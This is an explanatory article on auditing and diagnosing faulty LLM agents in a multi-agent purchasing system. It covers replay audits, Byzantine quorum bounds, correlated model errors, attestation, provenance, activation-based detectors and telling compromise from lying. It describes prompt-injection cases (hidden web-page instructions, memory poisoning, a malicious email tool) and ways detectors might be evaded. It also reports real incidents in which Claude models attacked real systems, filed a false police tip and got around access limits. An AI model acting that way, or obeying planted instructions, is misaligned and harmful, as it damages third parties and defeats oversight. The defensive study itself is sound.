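Providers often save money by storing a model's numbers with less precision, which is called quantization. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, 8-bit storage of the model's working memory. A variant, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens, but it requires the provider to send compressed data about the model's internal state. Activation-DiFR also cannot show that the model generated the text, since a provider could run the right model over text from elsewhere.

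Other audits don't need a shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that compares samples from a service with samples from a trusted model, and another that ranks a service's reply against about 100 replies from the trusted model. The second could not reliably detect 8-bit quantization. A simpler test measures how probable the service's tokens are, on average, under the trusted model, but a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model.

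D could check replies at temperature zero without a seed, but a dishonest provider could use the right model only for those requests. Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation would be stronger but are impractical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token reply.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an honest replay differs from B's text at 1% of tokens, and a substituted model differs at 10%. In a 200-token reply, D should expect 2 mismatches if B used the right model and 20 if it used the substitute. If mismatches are independent, the chance of at least c mismatches is

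P(X ≥ c) = Σ_{k=c}^{200} C(200, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^{200−k}

with p = 0.01 for the right model and p = 0.10 for the substitute.

| D flags a reply at | Honest replies flagged | Substituted replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mismatches | 5.2% | 0.0008% |
| 8 mismatches | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 10 mismatches | 0.004% | 0.35% |
| 12 mismatches | 0.0001% | 1.7% |

A threshold of 8 keeps both error rates at or below about one in 1,000. If D checks 500 honest replies a day, it will still raise a false alarm about every two days. A threshold of 10 reduces this to about one false alarm every 50 days. A substitute that stays in place will probably fail the next check even if it passes one.

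These figures depend on the assumed rates. Karvonen and colleagues found that models with minor changes often match the original at more than 95% of tokens. If a quantized model differed at 4%, a threshold of 8 would catch only slightly more than half of its replies. Over 2,000 tokens, D would expect 20 mismatches from the right model and 80 from the quantized one, so it could easily tell them apart. Mismatches may also cluster in passages where many wordings are equally good, so D should set its threshold using honest replies from the actual system.

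D also has to check the affected replies. If it checks one in 20 at random and the provider substitutes the model for only ten replies, D has a 60% chance of checking none of those ten.

Even a reply that D checks can pass with a crucial word changed. If B runs the right model and then replaces "open" with "closed", it adds only one mismatch to the expected two. δ at that word may be better evidence than the total, since rounding is unlikely to reverse a strong preference for "open". D should therefore check the status field separately.

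Whatever threshold D sets, an honest reply could exceed it by chance, so a flag gives D grounds to suspect B, but not to believe that B is faulty in the sense used here.

### When a replay reproduces the bad answer

Suppose a competitor hacks the supplier's website and hides a line telling automated readers to report that the supplier has closed. B visits the page, and its model follows the instruction. B's log contains the real page, the receipt for the visit is valid, and the status "closed" is permitted.

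D and E then run the same model on the same page with the same random numbers. Their copies follow the instruction too, so all 200 tokens match. Statistical tests also find nothing wrong, because they compare B's text with the model's output, not with the facts. Hardware attestation doesn't help either, because B is running the right software.

If B's protocol is "run this model on your record", B has followed it and is correct. The company could add the rule "never follow instructions in a web page", which would make B faulty. The replay still would not show the fault, because the reference copy breaks the same rule.

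Requiring a quotation gives A a better chance of noticing. B has to quote a passage that shows the supplier has closed, and the hidden instruction may be the only one it can find. A's software can reject a quotation that does not appear in the visible text of the page. But if the competitor plants an ordinary closure notice instead, B can quote it accurately, and every check will pass. A would then need a report based on a different source, such as a phone call to the supplier.

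## Combining reports from other agents

A second source helps A only if A can judge how much evidence its report adds. Suppose G sends C a payment receipt with no amount, which G's protocol forbids. The connection identifies G as the sender, but the receipt is unsigned. C believes that G is faulty and tells A, but has no proof to forward.

As with any report from a peer, A then believes only that if C is correct, C believes that G is faulty. So at least one of C and G is faulty, but A can't tell which.

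Schlögl and Schmid prove this under two assumptions. C's protocol must allow the accusation only when C believes it, and the reported fact must stay true once it is true. Faultiness meets the second assumption because, in this model, an agent that becomes faulty remains faulty. "The supplier has closed" does not meet it, since the supplier may reopen while the message is in transit, but adding a date, as in "The supplier was closed on 3 March", makes the statement permanently true.

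### Reports that pass through several agents

Chandy and Misra showed that news of an event can reach agent A only along a chain of messages. With Byzantine faults, any agent in the chain could have made the news up. Kuznets and colleagues proved in 2019 that a correct A can come to believe that an event happened at another agent only if some chain runs from the event to A through agents that are all still correct when they send their messages.

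To see why, suppose E observes an event and the only chain from E to A runs through a faulty agent C. In another possible run, E observes nothing, but C sends A the same message. A's record is the same in both runs, so A cannot believe that the event happened. The general proof applies the same construction to the whole system. In the second run, correct agents with no reliable chain to A do nothing, while the faulty agents between them and A repeat the messages they sent in the first.

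A cannot apply this condition directly, because its record does not show which agents are correct. Schlögl and Schmid's 2023 theorem instead uses report chains, which A can count. A report chain is the sequence of agents through which a claim reached A, including the agent that first made it. If D tells C that G is faulty and C passes this on to A, the chain is C, D. Any faulty agent in a chain makes the report unreliable.

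Let X be the set of agents that A already believes to be faulty. A believes a claim if it has received it through more than

f − |X|

report chains that have no agent in common and contain no member of X. In every run where A is correct, the members of X account for |X| of the possible faults, so at most f − |X| other agents are faulty. Each of these can spoil only one chain, because no agent appears in two. At least one chain therefore consists entirely of correct agents, and the claim is true.

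If C, E and F all tell A that G is faulty, but each heard it from D, their reports count as one because D is in all three chains and a faulty D could have caused them all. A correct C must include D in the chain, because hearing D's claim does not make C believe it. A language model that repeats D's message as its own finding breaks this rule, so the software around the model should attach the chain.

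### The algorithm with seven agents

Applying the theorem to accusations is circular, since the number of reports A needs depends on whom it already believes to be faulty. Schlögl and Schmid solve this with an algorithm that starts from direct evidence and repeats:

1. Put into X every agent that has sent A an obviously faulty message or a report of its own fault.
2. Add A itself if its record shows that it broke its protocol.
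3. For each remaining agent, ignore accusations that passed through a member of X. If more than f − |X| disjoint chains are left, add the accused agent to X.
4. Repeat step 3 until it adds nobody.

The designer can work out in advance which messages are obviously faulty, so A only has to compare its record with a list of them. The algorithm finishes in a bounded number of steps.

With n = 7 and f = 2, it might run like this:

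| What A has recorded | X so far | Disjoint reports needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D each accuse G | empty | 3 | nobody added |
| B sends an offer without a price | empty | none, the evidence is direct | B added |
| The same two accusations, counted again | B | 2 | G added |
| E accuses F | B, G | 1 | F added |

X now has three members, although f, the assumed maximum number of faulty agents, is two. Schlögl and Schmid prove that this cannot happen to a correct agent if that limit holds, so either A is faulty or the engineers set f too low.

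A should not remove F on this evidence. Either F is faulty or E accused it falsely, so one of them is the third faulty agent and the number of faulty agents exceeds f. The case against G is also weaker now, because it relied on f. If four agents could fail, B, C, D and E might all be faulty while F and G are correct. Only the case against B is unaffected, because B sent an obviously faulty message. At this point A should stop declaring agents faulty and alert a person.

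The algorithm can also miss a conclusion. Suppose C and D accuse G, E accuses F, and A has no direct evidence against anyone. The algorithm adds nobody. But if G were correct, C and D would both be faulty, and so would either E or F, which exceeds the limit of two faulty peers. G must therefore be faulty. There are only 22 possible sets of at most two faulty peers among six, so A's software could check each set against the reports.

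The theorem also covers other lasting facts, such as a closure on a given date. Sometimes A also needs evidence that other agents believe the fact, for instance when it relies on them to act on it. To believe that at least k agents who will stay correct also believe that an event happened, A needs k + f − |X| disjoint chains. With k = 2, f = 2 and an empty X, A needs four chains.

### Why agreement needs more agents

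These counts apply to what one agent believes. Getting all correct agents to make the same decision is harder and requires n ≥ 3f + 1, the bound from the generals problem. The purchasing system only just meets this bound.

The bound follows from two conditions on the quorum q, the number of signed votes that a decision needs. The agents cannot wait for votes that faulty agents may never send, so q can be at most n − f. Two conflicting decisions would require at least 2q − n agents to vote both ways. Only faulty agents do this, and there are at most f of them, so 2q − n > f makes conflicting decisions impossible. Substituting the largest allowed quorum, q = n − f, gives n > 3f.

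With six agents, q could be at most 4, so two quorums might share only two members, both faulty. A could still receive three disjoint reports and believe them, but the agents could not be sure of agreeing on how to respond.

### Whether the bounds apply to language models

Researchers disagree about whether to use the 3f + 1 requirement for language-model agents. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) adopts it unchanged for networks where message delays eventually stay within a limit. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) assumes a fixed limit on delay from the start and requires only that fewer than half of the agents be faulty. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) says it is unclear how the classical guarantees carry over to agents whose behavior depends on prompts and chance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI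 Agents* rejects those guarantees, as described earlier.

The bound guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that a group of models told to reach agreement will follow one instead of improvising its own voting procedure. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports experiments in which such groups often failed well within the bound until ordinary software discarded the most extreme proposals.

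*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses a smaller number, 2f + 1, because it treats a model's errors as crashes. That is a poor reason, because a mistaken agent, unlike a crashed one, still casts a vote, and its wrong vote looks like any other. But 2f + 1 can be enough if one trusted program collects all the votes, since three right answers out of five outvote two wrong ones, even malicious ones. The larger number is for systems without a trusted counter, where a faulty agent can tell different peers different things. In the purchasing system, A would be the obvious counter, but A may itself be faulty.

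So the bounds carry over if ordinary software runs the voting, signs each agent's vote and prevents agents from voting twice. Which agents count towards f remains in dispute. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* includes agents that make honest mistakes, and applies the limit f to each agent's neighbours instead of the whole system. Counting honest mistakes makes f large if models err often.

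### Valid votes for an invalid action

He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, count honest mistakes separately. In their example, several AI validators review a request to give a service account write access to a production system. They all see the same evidence, sign one vote each and answer on time, but they approve the request even though it breaks a rule that keeps two parts of the system apart. He and Yu call this an epistemic fault, meaning a wrong judgment by an agent that follows the voting protocol.

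They keep f for Byzantine agents and add two budgets for the rest:

- **e** limits how many honest validators endorse the same invalid action. The true number may exceed e only with some small probability δ.
- **u** limits how many honest validators fail to support a valid action, because they reject it, abstain, time out or give an unusable answer. The true number may exceed u only with probability ε.

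The quorum must then satisfy three conditions:

| Requirement | Condition | With n = 7 and f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No invalid action is approved | q > f + e | if q = 5, e can be at most 2 |
| No two conflicting decisions | 2q − n > f | q must be at least 5 |
| Valid actions can be approved | q ≤ n − f − u | q can be at most 5 − u |

Only q = 5 works, and only if u is 0. Suppose three of the five honest validators misread a closure notice in the same way and approve a needlessly expensive order. If the two Byzantine validators also approve it, the order goes through with five valid signatures, and the two validators that read the notice correctly cannot stop it.

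With a quorum of six, an invalid order would pass only if a fourth honest validator made the same mistake, but two silent Byzantine validators could then block every order. Even with a quorum of five, they can block a valid order if one honest validator times out. To allow for one timeout, the company would need nine validators and a quorum of six. That setup would also tolerate identical mistakes by three honest validators instead of two. It helps only if the two new validators don't make the same mistakes as the old ones.

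Honest mistakes don't threaten agreement itself, because an honest validator signs only one vote. Counting them as Byzantine is therefore safe, but it requires more validators. He and Yu give the bound for that approach as n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1, which means 13 validators instead of seven when f = 2 and e = 2.

They also prove that no rule based only on counting votes can guarantee valid decisions unless something limits the validators' errors, since the same signed votes could accompany a valid or an invalid action. If copies of one model can fill a quorum by themselves, and some flaw makes them all approve the same invalid action with probability p, the risk of an invalid decision is at least p however many copies the company adds. The company could avoid depending on the error rate by adding an outside check, such as a program that tests the order against company rules.

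Epistemic faults also affect accusations. The disjoint-chain theorem assumes that a correct agent reports only what it believes in the strict sense, so that the report is true. A language model can violate this assumption by sincerely reporting something false. If up to e honest agents may make the same false accusation, A needs f + e + 1 disjoint reports instead of f + 1. With f = 2 and e = 2, A needs five reports, so B, C, D, E and F would all have to accuse G. Allowing accusations only after a mechanical check has failed would be better, because it keeps e close to zero.

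### How often models make the same mistake

The size of e depends on whether agents fail independently. Engineers have tested a similar assumption in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million test inputs, different versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

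In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same error when testing whether three points fit inside a given circle. They computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Using a different coding agent or programming language often did not prevent this error.

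Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which two others could easily outvote. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement voting would have given if the programs had failed independently. With programs from a single model, the figure fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

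Purchasing agents mostly judge claims rather than write programs, and there the results are worse. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, seven judges would be worth 2.1, and no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independence predicted fewer than one. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreement, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

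*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered legal questions wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

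### What diversity can achieve

Using different models is the usual remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much to expect from it. If two agents accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

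If two agents each accepted 10% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. At those correlations, both agents would accept 4.2% of false claims if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families. Halving each agent's error rate would help more than switching families, lowering the 4.2% to 2.0%. In the study's tests, pairing models from different families lowered the rate of shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

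Choosing models by their measured behaviour seems to work better than choosing by brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for measured diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers by majority vote on all ten benchmarks, although the difference on TruthfulQA was only 0.18 per 100 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more unanswered. In He and Yu's terms, diversity lowered e and raised u on this test. A purchasing company might welcome that, since a person can review an undecided order before the company pays.

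However, measuring how often two models are wrong together does not show how often three or more will be. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of them. Those rates fit at least three cases. If the agents' errors are independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. If the number of wrong agents is always odd, all three are wrong on one question in four. If that number is always even, they are never all wrong together.

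In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models studied failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No vote among those models could have got these problems right. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all the models would fail together on only 2.3% of problems. With 17 cases, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

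### Estimating the limits

The company should therefore test all its agents together and count how many make the same mistake on each task. The researchers He and Yu propose using tasks with known answers, then choosing e so that even a cautious estimate of the chance that more than e agents make the same mistake stays below δ. They illustrate the effect with invented figures for seven validators and f = 1. Seven copies of one model, with e = 5 and u = 2, could not form a valid quorum, because it would have to include at least seven validators and at most four. A mixture of three model families, with e = 2 and u = 1, could use a quorum of five.

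Rare failures need large tests. Suppose the company gives its agents 500 false closure notices, and three honest agents never accept the same one. The 95% upper limit on the chance of such a failure is

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

The company would need about 3,000 notices without a failure to show that the chance is below one in 1,000, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. The result also applies only to notices like those in the test. He and Yu recommend that the test include poisoned evidence that all the validators share. They also recommend repeating the test whenever a model, prompt or data source changes, and typically every 30 days even if nothing has changed.

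Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The company can ask each agent to judge "the supplier is open" and "the supplier is closed" separately. If two agents accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses their shared error. The check can therefore show that e is too low, but it can't confirm that e is high enough.

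No such test can establish f, because an attacker chooses when and how to attack. The engineers can instead list what could compromise several agents at once. If B, C and D run on the same model, for example, f should be at least 3. Guaranteeing agreement would then require at least ten agents, and A would need four disjoint reports instead of three. With seven agents, f = 2 is defensible only if no three share a model, a server, a signing key or a source of web pages, and if the company is willing to assume that only one group with a shared dependency fails in any run. If two separate pairs could fail in the same run, f would have to be 4.

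## Telling compromise, malfunction and lying apart

Which other agents are likely to fail along with B depends on why B fails. The theorems so far let A conclude that B is faulty, or that either B or C is, but not why.

### Why the theorems give no cause

In the framework of Kuznets and colleagues, a faulty action is an event of the form

fake(i, x ↦ y)

where i is the agent, x is what it really did and y is what it recorded having done. Suppose B tells A that the supplier has closed, but B's log says that it reported "open". The run then contains

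fake(B, send "closed" ↦ send "open")

A memory bug, an intruder who edited the log, and a lying agent hiding the evidence would all produce this event, because the framework models both malfunction and malice as interference by the environment.

The model therefore does not include the cause of B's failure. The environment's history lists every event and marks it as correct or faulty, but even someone who read all of it would not learn why B failed.

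A designer could include the cause of B's fault in the description of each run. Agent A would then know the cause only if it were the same in every run that fits A's record. But a liar can send exactly what a malfunctioning agent would have sent, so B's messages cannot separate the two, and A needs evidence from inside B. Even if B reports its own fault, the report shows only that B is faulty, not the cause.

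### Different causes, different remedies

If a thief has B's signing key, the company should revoke the key, and B can continue with a new one. If B's software confuses two companies with similar names, a programmer has to fix it, and a new key would not help. If B's model misreports suppliers because its training rewarded making sales by any means, the company should stop relying on that model wherever it runs.

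The cause also shows which other agents to check. A stolen key affects only B, but a poisoned web page may affect every agent that read it, and a model's tendency to lie may affect every agent that runs on that model. In the last two cases, f = 2 may already be too low.

The three causes differ in what has gone wrong inside B:

- **Compromise:** someone without authority has altered B's inputs, code, credentials or model weights (the numbers that the model learned in training).
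- **Malfunction:** all of these are intact, but B processes its inputs wrongly.
- **Lying:** B asserts something that B itself does not hold true.

"Hold true" needs a practical meaning for a program, and how B uses the information elsewhere is a better guide than the formal notion of belief. In the formal sense, an agent believes whatever follows from its record, even if its model never worked it out. If B tells A that a supplier has closed, but B's working notes list the supplier as open and B keeps asking it for quotes, B does not hold its own claim true. If the notes also say "closed", B is probably mistaken. The definition doesn't require malice, and it covers claims that B made up without any view on whether they were true.

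The causes can combine. A hidden instruction on a web page may make B lie, and then the company has to deal with the page before it judges the model. It makes sense to check for compromise first, by comparing B's inputs, code and keys with what the company approved. If the error persists with clean inputs and approved software, it suggests malfunction or lying. To tell those two apart, an investigator needs to know whether B itself relies on what it claimed.

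### Attestation of code and weights

Attestation is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software is running on a machine. When B's machine loads its software, the hardware computes a hash of it, which can also cover the model's weights. A sends B a fresh random number so nobody can reuse an old answer. The hardware signs the number and the hash together, using a key the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A then compares the hash with that of the approved version.

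If B's software doesn't match the approved version, either an intruder changed it or it was updated without A being told. A match doesn't rule out malfunction or lying, since approved software can do both.

Attackers can also fake a match by stealing an attestation key, which lets them make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted these keys from Intel processors using software alone. Intel fixed that flaw, but TEE.fail, published in 2025, extracts such keys with a cheap device placed between the processor and memory. TEE.fail requires physical access, so the main danger comes from whoever hosts B.

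An attacker without the key can still have a compromised machine forward A's question to a clean machine and return the clean machine's answer. This works unless the signed evidence also identifies the key that secures B's connection. An attacker can also break in after the software has loaded, which doesn't change the hash.

Hijacking an agent's prompt leaves its weights, code and signing key intact, so attestation cannot reveal it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its memory, its tools and its coordination with other agents, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is almost true by definition, because such an attack leaves the other layers unchanged, but it is a useful warning to anyone who treats a valid attestation as proof of good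 behaviour.

Backdoors planted during training also pass attestation if the company approved the weights without noticing them, because the approved hash was computed from weights that already contained the backdoor. If B uses a commercial model through its provider, the company can attest only its own software and has to rely on the provider or the statistical audits described earlier to check the weights.

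### Signed identities

Two protocols show how agents identify themselves. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes a card listing its name, address, skills and accepted login methods, and the publisher can sign the card. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools, a client can present an access token to show that it has permission to use a tool.

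These measures help A tell B from an impostor. But a card's signature does not cover later messages, so the purchasing system still needs signed messages for A to prove to C what B said.

A would also see a valid signature if a thief had copied B's key. The thief's messages would be missing from B's own log, and they might come from a machine that B never uses. Either discrepancy suggests theft, but a dishonest B could also cause the first by leaving its own messages out of its log. Keeping the key inside attested hardware makes it harder to copy.

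If a web page has hijacked B, B signs the false report with its own key, and the identity check passes. Tools that were malicious from the start also pass. According to the survey, an agent cannot distinguish a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one, and the malicious server's tool descriptions can contain hidden instructions that make the agent leak data.

### Where the inputs came from

To check for a hijacked prompt, an investigator needs a record of where each of B's inputs came from, known as its provenance. The software around B's model can label every piece of text that enters the model's context with its source, the time, a hash and whether that source may give B instructions. If B falsely reports a closure, the investigator can then list everything the model had received. A page with a hidden line addressed to automated readers suggests compromise. If the list contains only the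 supplier's genuine page, which shows "open", malfunction or lying becomes more likely.

The labels have to persist in memory. The survey describes an agent that retrieves a malicious document during a routine search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. In MINJA, another attack the survey covers, the attacker only sends the agent queries, yet 98.2% of attempts to plant a false memory succeeded. When B's model summarizes its history, the summary should therefore carry the label of the least trusted text that went into it, so that B doesn't later mistake an attacker's sentence for its own note.

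A label identifies a text's source but doesn't show whether the text is true, since even a trusted source can be wrong. Provenance can show that B read a suspicious line but not that the line caused B's mistake, because B might have ignored it and made the same mistake for another reason.

### Rerunning the task in a clean context

A clean-context rerun can show whether the line caused the error, because it changes one input and keeps the rest the same. The replay described earlier instead keeps every input the same, to check whether B followed its protocol.

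Suppose the engineers run B's task 20 times with the original page and 20 times with a copy that lacks the hidden line. If B reports a closure 18 times with the original and once with the copy, the line almost certainly caused the error. If the counts are 18 and 17, the cause lies elsewhere, and the engineers can repeat the test on a fresh installation of the approved software. If the error disappears, something has altered B's installation.

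Detecting rare errors takes many more runs. If B's model makes a mistake in 1% of runs, 20 reruns have an 82% chance of showing no mistake, and the engineers might wrongly blame the page for the original error. They would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Anthropic runs each of its evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, according to Park's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

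Malfunction and lying can both persist after suspicious inputs are removed, so to tell them apart, the engineers can remove a reason to lie. If B's instructions reward it for business with one supplier, the engineers can rerun the task without the reward. Lies told for the reward should then become rarer, while ordinary mix-ups between similar names should stay about as common. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a reward can also bias how a model reads an ambiguous page, and a model that recognizes the rerun as a test may behave better than usual.

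### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, tested whether these numbers reveal a compromised agent whose messages look ordinary. Their system, AcMAS, works as follows:

1. It runs agents on tasks without attacks and records the final layer's activations at the last token of each response. It scales each list to length one and averages them to get a typical pattern, μ.
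2. For each new response, with activations h, it calculates the distance from that pattern: δ = 1 − ⟨h/‖h‖, μ⟩, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product.
3. It flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.12 in the experiments.

The researchers attacked agents with disguised prompts, misleading tool outputs and false memories. They compared AcMAS with G-Safeguard, which learns to recognize attacks by analyzing the network of messages between agents. The table gives their results for asynchronous systems, like the one the purchasing agents form. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most compromised agents and most of the agents it flags are compromised.

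| Attack | Test data | AcMAS, F1 | AcMAS, healthy agents flagged | G-Safeguard, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised prompts | CSQA | 0.94 | 5% | 0.46 |
| Disguised prompts | GSM8K | 0.94 | 6% | 0.44 |
| Misleading tool outputs | InjecAgent | 0.92 | 7% | 0.41 |
| False memories | PoisonRAG | 0.94 | 5% | 0.43 |
| False memories | HotPotQA | 0.93 | 6% | 0.42 |

In synchronous systems, AcMAS did slightly better (0.93 to 0.95) and G-Safeguard much better (0.69 to 0.74). AcMAS doesn't need common rounds because it evaluates each response separately. About 50 attack-free examples were enough to establish the typical pattern, and each check added about 0.2% to the time of a model call. Choosing the threshold means trading false alarms against missed detections. At a threshold of 0.08, AcMAS flagged 12% of healthy agents, and at 0.16 it missed 15% of compromised ones.

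These are strong results for detecting hijacked agents, which attestation and signatures miss. But at a 5% false-positive rate, a company that ran 500 checks a day on healthy agents would get 25 false alarms a day.

The study is also much less informative about causes than its scores suggest. All its faulty agents were victims of planted text, so it does not show how AcMAS would respond to an honest mistake or a lie. AcMAS measures how unusual a response is, and responses to an unfamiliar but legitimate task are unusual too. Xu and colleagues report that performance drops when agents move to a new kind of work, and recovers once the typical pattern includes 50 to 100 examples of that work. If B lied regularly while the engineers were collecting their examples, its lies would be part of the typical pattern.

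Attackers may also adapt, for instance by shifting B's activations gradually, which Xu and colleagues leave as an open problem. Their method needs access to the model's internals, so it works if B runs an open-weight model but not if B reaches its model through a provider. Even with an open model, A has to trust that B's machine reports the real activations.

AcMAS can also push a flagged agent's activations back towards the typical pattern and have it answer again. This reduced the success rate of attacks from 85–91% to 2–5%. However, it doesn't remove the poisoned page or memory, which is still there for the next task.

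A lie detector would instead need to compare activations from honest statements with activations from statements that the model does not believe. Researchers have trained classifiers, called probes, to tell the two apart, but they requested or staged most of the lies in the training data. A probe that recognizes those lies may miss one that a model tells for its own reasons.

### An email tool that changed after approval

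In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a tool that let AI assistants send email, was secretly copying every message to an outside address. Its first 15 versions had worked as described, but the next one added a line of code that made the copies.

An agent using the tool would have noticed nothing, because the tool's reply that it had sent the email was true. Checking the publisher's identity would not have revealed the problem either, since the new version came from the same source as the old ones. Comparing hashes would have shown that the code was no longer the version a company had reviewed. The change counts as compromise here because the users had not approved it. Rerunning the tool with different emails would have produced the hidden copy each time. A tester who watched the outgoing traffic as well as the tool's replies could therefore have traced the copying to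 the code rather than to a particular message.

### Test agents with a false briefing

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyzes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

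The models were running the software Anthropic intended, so attestation would have passed. A provenance record would have traced the false statement to the people who set up the test, whom the models had good reason to trust. An input was wrong even though no attacker had altered it, and on that evidence alone, one might excuse the models.

Anthropic reran one transcript after editing it to include stronger signs that the systems under attack were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, although it recognized that real harm was now more likely. The false briefing therefore cannot fully explain this model's behavior, and correcting the configuration would not be enough to fix it.

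An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 seems more likely to have been sincerely mistaken. SecurityWeek reports that in 87% of its reasoning, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorized exercise, and in only 1% did it raise the possibility that they belonged to an outsider. When asked afterwards, it consistently said it had believed its actions were authorized. A lying model would say the same, so the reasoning it wrote during the attack is better evidence. Even so, a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that drives its actions.

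Finding such evidence takes work even when the logs are complete. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one countermeasure that does not depend on whether an agent is compromised, malfunctioning or lying. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

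### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The police learned of this 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

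The tip was a properly completed form, so its format did not prove that the sender was faulty. A signed agent identity would have shown the police that the tip came from an AI system, but not that it was false. Attestation would not have helped, because the model was the one Anthropic meant to test.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. The report also describes cases in which Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. In one case Park describes, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly. Anthropic found most of the cases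 by reviewing transcripts.

None of these accounts mentions a planted instruction or stolen credentials, so compromise is unlikely. It is harder to tell whether this was malfunction or lying. Claude had no information about the murder, and a person who sent such a tip knowing they had none would be lying. But if Claude treated the form as practice material, it was mistaken about where it was acting and may not have meant the tip as a claim. Its reasoning at the time would be the best evidence of which it was.

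Another test is to rerun the tasks with an explicit ban on submitting real forms. Park reports that Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated clearly which actions were allowed. If the tips stopped, better instructions would be part of the remedy, but if they continued, the model itself would need to change. Anthropic didn't give Fortune's reporters any results from such a test, but its report says the company is modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

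The table shows what each observation would typically reveal about B under each cause.

| Observation | Compromise | Malfunction | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Fails if code or weights changed; passes after a hijacked prompt or key theft | Passes | Passes |
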